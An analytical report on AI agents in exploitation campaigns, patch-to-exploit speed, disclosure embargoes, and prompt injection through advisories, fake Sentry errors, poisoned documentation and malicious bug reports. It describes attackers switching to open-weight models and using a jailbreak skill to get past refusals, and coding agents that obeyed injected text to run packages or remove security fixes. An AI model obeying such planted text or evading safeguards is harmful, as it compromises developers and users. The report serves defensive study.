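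The notes list what was finished, what was blocked and what to do next, so a new session could continue the work. One refers to material "requested by user". Another covers a long scan that the user interrupted, then lists plans to speed up the next one with a quick preliminary check and shorter timeouts. So a person was setting tasks and stopping runs while the agents did much of the engineering.

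A good deal of that engineering dealt with failure. On 1 September the attacker's program was working through 517 targets, and a file from the same day sorts 291 failed targets by cause:

- at 161, the attack ran but the expected output never appeared;
- at 60, the attacker could run code but could not create an administrator account;
- at 56, the server did not accept a necessary change to its settings;
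- 12 timed out, and two failed for other reasons.

The project then divided the 60 account failures by cause, so that later attempts could address each cause separately. It also found that its program had wrongly counted some attacks as successful before any connection had opened, because a success message appeared in the program's instructions. The CVE-Bench audit had found a similar mistake in one of the graders.

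Blackpoint concludes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". It found no evidence that a model had discovered a zero-day, chosen hundreds of targets and compromised them without human involvement. GreyNoise's timeline is consistent with this, since it includes the request for permission. The agents seem to have reduced the work of keeping a large campaign going, since someone would otherwise have had to debug hundreds of small failures.

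The two accounts describe the same campaign, and SC Media's *PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents* also treats them that way. Hunt.io's *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, published in October, reconstructs an AI-driven attack from an operator's open directories and reports victims in more than 45 countries. It is less clear whether the same operator ran both.

### From patch to attack without a human

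In early September, Google's threat intelligence group said it had not yet observed attackers using fully autonomous pipelines, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). But it had seen a fairly close case, in which an attacker gave a coding chatbot written instructions and used it to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of credentials in less than six hours.

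Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Google Threat Intelligence Group said in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that agentic activity had crossed "a significant threshold". The main finding was a system Google calls exploit_agent, which it had discovered on an exposed staging server.

NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* quotes Google's description of the system. It uses several language models, some frontier and some running locally, to monitor popular web applications continuously. When a developer releases a patch, the system compares the code before and after, works out what the change may have fixed, drafts an exploit and runs it without needing anyone's approval.

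In the PaperCut campaign, a person opened a workspace four days after the advisory and decided that PaperCut was worth attacking. With exploit_agent, a patch triggers the process without anyone having to choose the target. If exploit_agent works as Google describes, the owner of an unpatched website no longer gains time when attackers are busy with something else.

According to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*, Google also says that patched flaws suit language models because the model can concentrate on a limited set of sources, such as code versions, release notes, security research and proofs of concept, whereas a zero-day requires a wider search. The PaperCut agents started with much the same material, as did CVE-GENIE in the laboratory.

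In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, says most attackers still target known, unfixed problems, only faster and on a larger scale. The article also mentions attackers who altered a coding agent's configuration to install a backdoor, which is an example of planted instructions.

### What Google saw and what it inferred

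Google found the software on the server, along with data stolen from victims. The server also held scripts for exploring a victim's network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs for controlling a web server remotely. Another script removed webshells left by rival attackers. Based on the victim data, the targets appeared to be French websites in media, entertainment and education.

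The evidence for a Russian-speaking attacker is weaker. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that it consists of Russian-language comments in the code, including one about where to enter the keys for AI services. Comments can show what language their writer used, but someone else may have operated the system. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* is more cautious, saying that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

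It is also unclear whether the data was stolen using exploits that exploit_agent wrote. NDTV notes that Google does not explicitly link the two and gives no number of victims. The attackers could have guessed a password, since the server had scripts for guessing them, or used an exploit that a person wrote.

Kelli Vanderlee, who co-wrote the report, went further in comments to Information Age, calling the case the first example Google had identified of an attacker using language models to automate the discovery of a flaw, the writing of an exploit and its use "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". This could mean that exploit_agent got in, or only that the attacker built it to get in. Either way, the server is good evidence that somebody built a system to attack without supervision and that whoever used the server had real victims, but weak evidence of how often the system succeeded.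 Many automatically written exploits may not work. Otto reports that hundreds of purported exploits appeared after two PHP patches in October, most of them broken and probably AI-generated.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months. This forecast is compatible with Google's November claim if the claim covers finding and exploiting a flaw, while the forecast covers a whole intrusion, in which agents would also move through the network and achieve the attacker's aim.

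These systems leave recognisable traces that can help defenders detect them. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* quotes Google's remark that they "currently trade stealth for velocity", though Google expects them to become stealthier. Detection must also be fast to help much against an attacker who can take over a domain in five minutes.

The evidence may be biased, because Blackpoint's reconstruction and Google's finding both depend on operators who left a server open to the internet. More careful operators would be harder to find, and their systems might be less conspicuous.

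### Why refusals by model providers did not apply

OpenAI's default safety filters reduced the number of exploits GPT-5.5 produced in ExploitGym to zero. The PaperCut attacker used OpenAI's Codex harness, but GreyNoise found that the harness was running a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download.

OpenAI can train its models to refuse requests and can filter the requests that reach its servers. Neither safeguard applied to the PaperCut attack, because the attacker's harness sent its prompts to a different company's model. OpenAI could make Codex harder to use with other companies' models, but an attacker could then switch to another harness.

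In its summary, GreyNoise doesn't say which version of the DeepSeek model was used or where it ran, so it is unclear whether a hosting company could have intervened. DeepSeek can train a model to refuse before publishing it, but whoever runs a copy can retry with new wording, change the standing instructions or retrain the model.

A case from May 2026 suggests that attackers prepare for refusals. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session in which an attacker ran a DeepSeek model inside a different harness, Hermes Agent. The set-up included a ready-made skill for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Unit 42 could not recover any further input from the attacker after the initial task.

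Until recently, lack of skill limited these models more than refusal did. All eight open-source models in the 2024 experiment failed on every flaw. By August 2026 a DeepSeek model was good enough for a large campaign, at least against web software, when it had a patch to study and an experienced attacker directing it. Many open-weight models may still fail against harder targets. GLM-5.1, for example, solved hardly any of the ExploitGym cases, although newer models may do better.

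Providers can still stop some attackers. Help Net Security reports that Google disabled the assets of a China-linked espionage group that had used Gemini to design an automated attack framework, and that the group got no further than trying to build it. But another China-linked group used a tool for switching between Claude, Gemini and Codex, which makes it easier to get around a refusal from any one of them. exploit_agent combines hosted and local models, so a provider would see at most the requests sent to its own service. A request to compare two versions of a program can also look like ordinary software maintenance.

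Attackers can also steal access to models. According to TechRadar, Google's incident-response unit Mandiant dealt with several cases in 2026 in which criminals ran models on victims' cloud accounts, sometimes costing more than $100,000 a day. Closing such an account stops that use, but the thief can still steal another. But Google considers the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers, so enforcement by providers can still hinder them by making attacks more expensive.

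The defences known to have blocked the attacker in the PaperCut campaign were on the victims' side. One was the web application firewall. Blackpoint found that endpoint security software, which monitors programs on individual machines, had also stopped some of the attacker's credential-collecting tools. The notes recorded this problem and ideas for getting around it, and later versions of the tools collected smaller pieces of data.

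## Vulnerability disclosure when a hint or a patch is enough

Coordinated disclosure works best if attackers first learn of a flaw from the advisory and then need time to turn it into an attack. The PaperCut attacker needed about four hours. In other cases from 2026, people worked from only a rough idea of what a flaw concerned, or from a patch with no description. Some maintainers now doubt that the usual embargo can work.

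### A hint about an OCaml flaw

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer science professor at Cambridge, helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, relays Madhavapeddy's August account of what happened when OCaml developers shared a security patch for discussion. Discussing a patch normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considers a release within a week or two reasonable. This time, his website began receiving suspicious requests within about ten minutes. The requests used a well-known trick to try to reach files outside the folder that a website is meant to serve.

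Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems monitor public code repositories. The timing is consistent with this, but scanners also send websites requests like these all the time, without any patch prompting them. The ten-minute gap is stronger evidence if the site rarely received such requests on an ordinary day.

His other result is easier to interpret. His own agents found the flaw after he gave them a hint. Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. As with the PaperCut attacker, the refusal didn't matter much because another company's model was available.

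This was one demonstration by an expert who already knew the flaw was real and could recognise the right answer. An attacker who hears a rumour has to sort true findings from false ones, and an agent that expects a flaw may well report one that isn't there. Madhavapeddy's test also doesn't show how much the hint helped. The same agents might have found the flaw if he had just asked them to look for problems, in which case secrecy would have protected users even less than he feared.

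### From a Drupal patch to an exploit in 51 minutes

The Drupal case is better documented. Drupal is an open-source system for running websites. On 18 May 2026 its security team announced that it would fix a serious flaw two days later and asked administrators to keep the time free. *CSIC Cyber Advisory Upcoming Highly Critical Drupal Release* (2026), a notice from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, repeats the team's statement that the flaw was in Drupal's core, scored 20 out of 25 for severity and didn't require an attacker to log in. According to Daily Security Review's *Drupal Issues Highly Critical Patch, Exploits Expected Within Hours* (2026), the team withheld the flaw's type and CVE number but said it would release the fix between 17:00 and 21:00 UTC on 20 May.

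*The Death of Patch-First* (2026), from the security company Miggo, describes how the company's researchers told Claude Code to watch the relevant branches of Drupal's code and left it running. After 64 idle minutes, six branches received new versions at the same moment. All six shared a 47-line change across three files, which the agent identified as the fix for an SQL injection flaw. It then set up a copy of the unpatched software and tried to attack it.

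Five attempts failed. After what Miggo calls "some nudging" from a researcher and two refinements, the attack extracted the administrator's hashed password from the test site. It stopped working once the team installed the patch. The model cost less than $10 to run.

The 51 minutes run from when the agent detected the patch, although Miggo also puts the time since publication at under an hour. Its timeline gives 5:12 and 6:03 UTC. These must be afternoon times, because Drupal's window didn't open until 17:00. Miggo doesn't say how many times the researcher stepped in. It also claims in the timeline that the exploit could run code on the server, but the steps in the report only demonstrate reading data. Miggo sells protection for sites that haven't patched yet, so it has an interest in concluding that patching is too slow.

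People could already analyze patches quickly without AI agents. When Drupal fixed another flaw in 2019, Cloudflare staff worked out the type of flaw from the patch within 15 minutes, and then wrote rules to block attacks. Miggo's new finding is that an agent can wait for the patch, find the change and do most of the work on an exploit for the price of a lunch.

Two exploits by other people appeared on GitHub about 12 and 18 hours after Miggo's agent detected the patch. But Tenable's *CVE-2026-9082 Highly Critical SQL Injection Vulnerability in Drupal Core* (2026), written just after the release, reported no attacks on real sites.

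Miggo says the advance notice did half the analytical work, which seems overstated. The researchers knew from the notice when to watch, but they found the flaw from the code. A schedule would add almost nothing for a system like exploit_agent, which watches for patches continuously, but it helps administrators a good deal. The DropTimes' *Drupal Security Advisories Highlight Need for AI Code Governance* (2026) argues that the notice gave administrators time to prepare before attackers had any useful detail.

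The two days before the release are also a small test of how much a hint reveals. Thousands of people knew that Drupal's core contained a severe flaw, but none of these accounts mentions anyone finding it before the patch. The core is large, so they still had a lot of code to search. Madhavapeddy's agents had a hint about what the flaw concerned, which probably narrowed their search much more.

### The PHP2Shell embargo

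In October an embargo failed on a much larger scale. It covered two flaws in the core of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security firm Calif reports a way to run code remotely |
| 24 August | Wiz, another security firm, reports its own findings |
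| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy servers |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers begin to circulate |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | More attempts reach Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes packages that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the patches and advisories |

News reports conflict on the planned disclosure date. Moses (2026), Amazon's chief information security officer, dates the first attempt to 17 October, four days before public disclosure, which puts disclosure on 21 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026) gives that as the planned date too. But Xataka's *Los fallos críticos de PHP acaban de hacerse públicos* (2026), which follows the PHP Foundation's chronology, says the project published a day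 early after the CVE numbers leaked. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) also lists the release as a day early. The planned date was therefore probably 22 October.

The leak on the 20th revealed very little. A pseudonymous user posted some information about the flaws on the forum Hacker News, and according to Xataka the numbers circulated without technical details and alongside incorrect claims. Calif then mistakenly released a video of a limited demonstration. Attempts against Amazon's decoys started about 11 hours after the numbers began circulating, well before Chainguard's packages made the fix available for comparison. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the official release, then hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it.

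So a vague leak may have been enough for some attackers, but it can't explain the attempt on 17 October, which came before every known leak. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying it remains unclear how the attacker obtained the information.

Someone who knew about the embargoed flaws may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. Independent discovery is quite plausible given how many others found them. OpenAI had independently traced Calif's finding to the same cause, Wiz ran a separate investigation, and PHP's maintainers had noticed the underlying problem in 2024. AI helped in several of these investigations, but Xataka points out that there is no evidence that AI explains the attempt on the 17th.

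Amazon couldn't say whether the early attempts would have succeeded against real systems. PHP2Shell involves memory errors, and a researcher at Pluto Security told TechRadar that memory randomisation, a standard defence, makes them hard to exploit from outside.

ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* reports that the security company Sophos withdrew its one finding of a successful break-in after further analysis. Another firm, VulnCheck, built an exploit that works against several PHP versions with the memory protection on. Publishing the patch showed attackers where the flaws were, but few seem to have been able to exploit them in the first days. An SQL injection flaw like Drupal's takes far less work to exploit.

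### What the speed statistics measure

Two annual reports supply most of the figures quoted on whether attackers exploit vulnerabilities before administrators patch them. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's subsidiary Mandiant, gives a mean time to exploit, which is the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation. Some accounts of the report give this mean as under seven days, and others as minus seven days.

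The mean can be negative because exploitation before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers exploit one flaw 30 days before its patch, another four days after and a third five days after. The mean is (−30 + 4 + 5) / 3, or minus seven days, although two of the three flaws were exploited only after the patch. The median, or middle value, is four days. A few flaws that were secretly exploited long before their patches can pull the mean below zero, so a mean of minus seven days does not mean that patches usually arrive a week too late.

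The measure also depends on how exploitation is defined. PHP2Shell would count as minus four days if an attempt on a decoy is enough. If the definition requires a successful break-in, PHP2Shell had no value on this measure in the days after the release. The measure leaves out most published vulnerabilities because it covers only flaws that somebody exploited.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives median patching times of 32 to 43 days. Even at the lower end, half of the cases took more than a month. A median doesn't show how much longer the slow half took, and some systems never receive a patch.

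Time to exploit and patching time measure different things, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the period of exposure. Time to exploit ends with the first attack anywhere in the world, while patching time describes what happens inside many separate organisations. Prompt patching can still be useful when time to exploit is negative, as it was with PaperCut. Exploitation began before there was a patch, but the attacker in the main campaign did not reach a first victim until four days after the first patch.

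Miggo's 51 minutes, by contrast, is how long a prepared team needed to build an exploit in a laboratory. Someone with a working exploit still has to find vulnerable sites and decide to attack them. If agents do those jobs too, the delay between building an exploit and using it may shrink, as it did with PaperCut.

### Shorter embargoes

PHP2Shell is a good argument for shorter embargoes. Several groups found the problem during the ten weeks between Calif's report and the patch. An embargo protects users only as long as attackers don't know about the flaw. If agents make independent discovery more common, each extra week carries more risk. Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay* reports that Amazon called for faster coordinated disclosure based on its findings.

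Maintainers may not be able to work any faster. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, says it receives more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Willison. The reports are also better than ever, so he can't dismiss them. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, said in response to Madhavapeddy that his project received about 20 reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something worth looking at.

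Risky Business' *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* describes the backlog of unpatched flaws from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding vulnerabilities with its Mythos model. Six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its partners had found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They had confirmed more than 1,500 serious ones, and almost 100 had patches. Publishing everything on a short deadline would have given attackers a long list of flaws without fixes.

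The existing procedures assume a slower pace too. The OCaml security team promises a first reply within three working days and, in that reply, another message within a week. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells volunteers that a short acknowledgement is enough at first. They can add a timeframe, such as two weeks for a first assessment, but only if they can keep to it. This is sensible advice for spare-time maintainers, since a rushed fix may be incomplete, as when PaperCut needed three emergency patches in five days.

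The PHP guide also recommends moving the discussion and the patch into GitHub's private reporting system. If the OCaml developers had kept their patch there, people watching public repositories would not have seen it. Private review takes little effort and works with an embargo of any length, but it makes outside review harder, and the privacy ends when the project publishes the code.

A shorter embargo reduces the risk from attackers who already know about a flaw, but it doesn't give administrators more time to update after the release, when everyone else can study the patch. For the many organisations that take over a month to update, this period after the release is longer than the embargo.

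### Leaving out the details

A project can keep its embargo and publish fewer details when the embargo ends. The best evidence for publishing less seems to be the 2024 experiment by Fang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of flaws with a description and 7% without. But when they removed the description, they didn't give the agent the patch instead. A real attacker has the patch, which was 47 lines in the Drupal case, and an agent that has read it has most of the information a description would have contained.

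Withholding a vulnerability's description works better while no patch exists. Drupal did this for two days, apparently successfully. Withholding it might also help for longer with closed-source software, where an attacker has to compare compiled programs, but the PaperCut agents compared two versions of a product without much delay.

Administrators, however, lose information that they can't easily get from a patch. According to Tenable, attackers without an account could exploit the Drupal flaw on sites that use PostgreSQL, one of several databases that Drupal supports. Owners of sites that use another database can infer from this detail that the update is less urgent for them. They can't infer it from Drupal's own score of 20 out of 25 or from the flaw's 6.5 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. The CVSS score alone might also have led the owner of a PostgreSQL site to wait.

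PHP2Shell shows the same need. According to Hacktron, the risk was highest where PHP runs inside the Apache web server, while nobody had demonstrated an attack on some other setups. PHP versions 5.4 to 7.3 get no official fix, so owners of sites running them have only the description to help them decide whether to move, pay for support or shut the site down.

The vendor already knows the detail missing from a patch. Defenders could run their own agents to recover it, but thousands of organisations would be paying to repeat the same work, and some would get it wrong. A single misreading may lead an administrator to leave an urgent patch until next month, whereas an attacker can misread nine patches out of ten and still exploit the tenth.

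It makes more sense to hold back a working exploit. According to Mynet, Moses says that most of the exploitation Amazon saw in the past came after someone had published a proof of concept. When an exploit is hard to build, as with PHP2Shell, keeping it private for a few weeks means attackers have to do that difficult work themselves. For the Drupal flaw, it would have delayed them by hours at most. Fake and broken proofs of concept make the tradeoff harder to judge, because they waste defenders' time too.

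### Fixes without an explanation

Some projects could go further and release a security fix as if it were routine maintenance. Attackers who follow advisories would miss it, and users who update regularly would be protected before anyone announced the vulnerability. This has some appeal for a project that makes many small changes in each release, because the fix wouldn't stand out.

Drupal could hardly have hidden the purpose of its fix. Six branches, some of them no longer supported, received the same change within moments, and that pattern alone suggests a security fix. If Madhavapeddy is right, the watchers read code and don't wait for an advisory. An agent can check every change to a popular project at modest cost, while most administrators postpone updates that look unimportant, so an unexplained fix would mislead administrators more than attackers.

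Overload is already pushing projects part of the way there. GitHub assigns CVE numbers to rclone's advisories. Rclone's maintainer says this used to take two or three days but now takes three to four weeks, so he releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in the changelog. Anyone who reads the changelog can see that the release matters for security. But many organisations rely on software that checks their systems against CVE numbers, and it has nothing to match until GitHub assigns one.

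### Automatic updates

Automatic updates could close much of the gap between 51 minutes and 32 days, because they remove the wait for a person to notice the release, judge it and find time to install it. They would also have suited PaperCut, which released patches in quick succession. Changing the wording of an advisory cannot close the gap.

Organisations have reasons not to trust automatic updates. Miggo wants its readers to move faster, but still says that large companies must test an update and plan how to reverse it. A faulty update can take down a hospital system, just as an attacker can. Automatic installation also gives whoever controls the update channel a way into every machine at once, which makes the channel attractive to supply-chain attackers.

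For PHP the practical obstacles are greater because several parties must act before a fix takes effect. PHP releases new source code, a Linux distribution packages it, a company rebuilds its software images, and someone restarts the processes that still run the old version. Distributors can have updates ready on release day only if they receive the fix in advance. Chainguard's early packages show the risk of sharing it in advance, since any one recipient can end the embargo for everybody.

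CISA relies on deadlines instead. Its shortest deadline for federal agencies is three days, less than a tenth of the lower median in the Verizon report. Patching within three days would have prevented the PaperCut attacker's first break-in if the first patch had been complete, but it would have been too slow against Miggo's agent. Agencies may also disable the software, which is useful because a working patch isn't always available in time.

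### Protection before the patch

Disabling software was the main response to PHP2Shell. Infobae's *Amazon detectó intentos de explotación de PHP2Shell días antes de que se* (2026) reports that the European Union's emergency response team advised sites to isolate their applications from public networks if they couldn't update immediately. The Netherlands, Belgium and France confirmed that they had suspended official services, and Japan recommended switching off websites in extreme cases. Many of these shutdowns began before the patch existed.

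Taking a site offline protects it from this attack, but its users are certain to lose the service, whereas the attack was only possible. Few break-ins were confirmed, which makes the shutdowns look excessive in hindsight, but the governments couldn't have known that at the time, and the shutdowns may have prevented some break-ins.

Filtering is less drastic. Miggo says large providers of web application firewalls typically learn about a flaw before publication, so they can have blocking rules ready when the patch comes out. Only this measure can be as fast as an agent, because the provider installs a rule for all its customers at once. However, a rule may miss a variant of the attack, and it doesn't protect servers that don't use such a provider. Telling more providers in advance would protect more servers, but it would also increase the number of people who could leak the flaw.

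Owners can sometimes turn off the vulnerable feature themselves. PHP's advisories listed settings that reduce the risk from PHP2Shell but don't eliminate it. Publishing such settings makes it hard to keep the details of a flaw secret, because the settings reveal which part of the program contains it.

PHP took that risk again on 23 October, when it disclosed another possible way to run code remotely before it had a finished fix. PHP judged an attack by this route unlikely because it would require an unusual combination of application code and configuration. It told users which feature to switch off until the next regular release and which applications could safely leave it on.

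## Advisories, bug reports and documentation as carriers of instructions

An agent helping an administrator fix a flaw may read the advisory, the CVE record and the pages it links to, the project's bug tracker, the broken application's error log and the documentation of any library it has to change. Different people can write to each of these sources, in some cases without any check, and any of those people may be able to influence the repair.

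### Who can write to the material

No central editor checks every claim in the CVE catalogue. Several hundred organisations, including software vendors, open-source projects and security companies, can issue CVE numbers for products in their remit, and each publishes the descriptions for the numbers it issues. VulnCheck, for example, wrote the description of a 2026 flaw in the networking library libssh2 (Peterson, 2026, *Death By 20,000 PoCs*). Outside researchers who report flaws often supply much of the wording.

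| Material | Who can write to it | Review before an agent can read it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | The organisation that issued the number | That organisation's own staff |
| Advisory on a project's GitHub page | The project's maintainers | Up to the project |
| GitHub's central advisory database | GitHub, though anyone can propose a correction | GitHub staff check some entries and import others unchecked |
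| Page linked from an advisory | Whoever controls the website | None once the link is public |
| Public bug tracker | Usually anyone with a free account | Usually none |
| Error log | Anyone who can make the application record an error | None |
| Shared library documentation | Outside contributors | A maintainer's approval |

An advisory contains only the address of a linked page, so the page can change after the advisory has been reviewed. The owner can rewrite it, or a stranger can buy the domain if it lapses. An agent that follows the link from the reviewed advisory then reads unreviewed text. Requiring an account on a bug tracker doesn't keep attackers out. Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, point out that attackers can create fake identities or get them from marketplaces.

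### Commands and false statements

An advisory, bug report or documentation page can contain a command unrelated to the repair, such as an order to send a password file to an outside address. It can also contain a false statement about the software, in which case the agent does its job properly but with wrong information.

A false statement as small as one wrong digit can mislead an agent. According to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026), the fixes for PHP2Shell are in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. Suppose a copy of the advisory gives 8.3.35 instead of 8.3.36. An agent that follows only its administrator's instructions, but checks its inventory against this copy, will report every server on 8.3.35 as safe and leave it open to attack.

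A filter that looks for commands would find none in that copy. The wrong version number has the same form as the right one, so to catch the error, the filter would need data on which release contains PHP's fix.

Text that names a harmful package as the remedy does tell the reader to install something, but so does nearly every genuine advisory. A filter strict enough to block this text would therefore also block the advice the agent was looking for.

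False statements are in one respect easier to check than commands, because an agent can compare them with a second source. It can look up the fixed version in the vendor's release notes, or find out who publishes a package and how long it has existed. But the second source must be independent, and many vulnerability databases copy from the CVE record, so several matching entries may repeat the same mistake.

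Advisories can contain false statements even when no attacker is involved. An agent that installed PaperCut's first patch, as the vendor's advisory instructed, would have been wrong to close the case because the patch was incomplete.

### Fake errors in Sentry

The Sentry service collects error reports from running applications. Websites send it their errors using a credential in the page's code, where any visitor can find it. The credential lets people submit errors but not read them, and Sentry documents it as safe to publish. Sentry also has an MCP server, a program that passes the collected errors to coding agents.

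Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an outsider can use this credential to submit a fake error containing a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on fixing a problem. When a developer later asks a coding agent to investigate unresolved errors, the agent fetches the fake one, treats the section as a diagnosis, and runs the recommended package with the developer's privileges. The package can then collect cloud keys, access tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

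Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and says more than 100 agents acted on injected errors in controlled tests. Pinggy, a software company that summarised the research, reports a success rate of 85% across more than 100 consenting organisations. If each organisation tested one agent, Tenet must have run about 120 tests or more for both figures to be correct.

The figure of 2,388 is hard to interpret. An exposed credential lets an outsider submit errors, but the attack also requires a developer who has connected an agent to Sentry and allows it to run packages.

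According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, agents ran the attacker's code even when told to ignore it. Tenet concludes that the only place left to catch the attack is in the running agent. However, Pinggy says most of the failed attacks involved agents that asked for confirmation before running an unfamiliar package. This precaution depends on the developer, who may well approve a package that appears to come from Sentry.

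According to VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code*, Tenet says it reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026, six days before publication. Tenet says Sentry acknowledged the problem and added a filter for a specific string, which Pinggy says came from the demonstration. The filter stops people who copy the demonstration exactly, but an attacker can get around it by rewording the text.

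Pinggy also reports Sentry's view that it can't solve the underlying problem as errors arrive, because genuine error messages contain code too. That is reasonable for error collection, but Sentry also controls the MCP server, which could at least attach trust labels to the fields that outsiders can fill in.

### Documentation with an extra package

The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub, which supplies coding agents with documentation for more than 1,000 programming interfaces. Outsiders contribute documents through GitHub, and a maintainer decides whether to accept them. Shmueli (2026), in *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great*, tested what happens if a maintainer accepts a bad document.

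Shmueli wrote two integration guides, one for the payment service Stripe and one for Plaid, which connects applications to bank accounts. Each guide included a nonexistent package in the installation steps, the code examples and a suggested rule for the project's instruction file. The agents received the guides from a local copy of Context Hub, so nothing harmful entered the public registry. He tested three Anthropic models at four effort settings, running each combination ten times per guide, for a total of 240 runs.

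| Model | Added the fake package | Changed the instruction file | Warned the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

In some sessions, Sonnet warned that the package was suspicious and added it anyway. Opus never added it to the code, but in 15 of the 40 Stripe runs it listed the package in the instruction file as a project dependency. A colleague or another agent who later opens that file finds the false statement in their own project, with no sign of where it came from.

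A higher effort setting didn't reliably help. At the highest setting, Opus warned about the package in all ten Plaid runs, compared with five at the lowest. With the Stripe guide, it changed the instruction file once in ten runs at the lowest setting and four to six times at the others. Shmueli suggests that an invented add-on seems more plausible for a service as widely used as Stripe, but cautions that the guides also differed in structure.

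The standing instructions told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation, and the Stripe request repeated this. Haiku's 80 out of 80 therefore mainly shows that it didn't question a package while doing what it was told. A real attack would also require someone to register the package name and the developer to install the package. Shmueli didn't test either step, though installing a project's listed packages is routine.

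He also skipped the maintainer's review, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a bad guide could get into Context Hub. His evidence on this is indirect. Maintainers accepted documentation within hours, and some core team members approved their own changes, while three proposed security fixes had received no review. A detailed vulnerability report from 12 March 2026 had no public reply when he audited the project on 20–23 March. Eleven days is not very long for a volunteer project, but it is a bad sign that documentation was handled so much faster. Shmueli develops a rival tool that doesn't accept community documents, so he benefits if readers distrust Context Hub.

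He mentions a related case in which Noma Security found that Context7, a documentation service run by Upstash, passed custom rules to agents without filtering them, so an attacker could supply the text. Upstash did publish a fix, on 23 February 2026.

### Bug reports that undo a security fix

Automated repair agents take a bug report, write a patch and propose it to the project. Przymus and colleagues used a small open-weight model to write 51 malicious reports for copies of five Python projects, including Django and pip. SWE-agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the attacker wanted.

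Thirteen of the reports were meant only to waste computing power and reviewers' time, and all of them did. Of the 38 meant to compromise security, 33 (87%) worked. These included all ten designed to elicit test code that could leak secrets or run remote commands, and ten of the 14 designed to introduce insecure code. The other 14 were designed to make the agent undo the fix for a published CVE, and 13 of them succeeded.

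To produce a reversal, the attacking model was given the code change that had fixed the CVE and wrote as an annoyed developer whose application no longer worked. In one Django example, the report named the CVE and acknowledged that the change was meant as a security measure, but complained that it rejected legitimate pages. SWE-agent removed the protection. The report was open about the purpose of the fix, and developers do sometimes complain, correctly, that a security fix has broken something, so a filter would have had to work out whether this complaint justified removing the fix.

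The researchers tried several filters before the repair stage. Two were general OpenAI models prompted to look for anything suspicious, and the others were models built to detect harmful or manipulative input.

| Filter | Leaks or remote commands (10) | Undone CVE fixes (14) | All reports (51) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 8 | 3 | 12 |
| Granite Guardian | 0 | 4 | 5 |
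| PromptGuard, two versions | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Llama Guard, two versions | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The general models caught most of the open requests for dangerous test code but fewer than half of the plausible complaints about a fix. The numbers are small, but they fit the distinction between commands and false statements. PromptGuard looks for attempts to override a model's instructions, and an attacker who files a bug report doesn't need to override them.

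Checks on the finished patches gave mixed results. Seven of the 14 patches that targeted a CVE fix failed the project's own tests, possibly because developers had added a test along with the original fix. CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, found nothing in any of the 51 patches. GitHub Copilot's automatic review made security comments on 30 but presented only one comment with high confidence, so a person would have had to read the rest and decide which mattered.

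Attackers also spend less than defenders. Writing a malicious report cost about $0.0003, while checking it with o4-mini cost about $0.0027 and running the repair agent cost about $0.87. Two experts found the reports plausible at first glance, though closer inspection would have exposed most of them. Maintainers who use a repair agent to save time are probably less likely to inspect each report that closely.

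### Repairs that pass the tests

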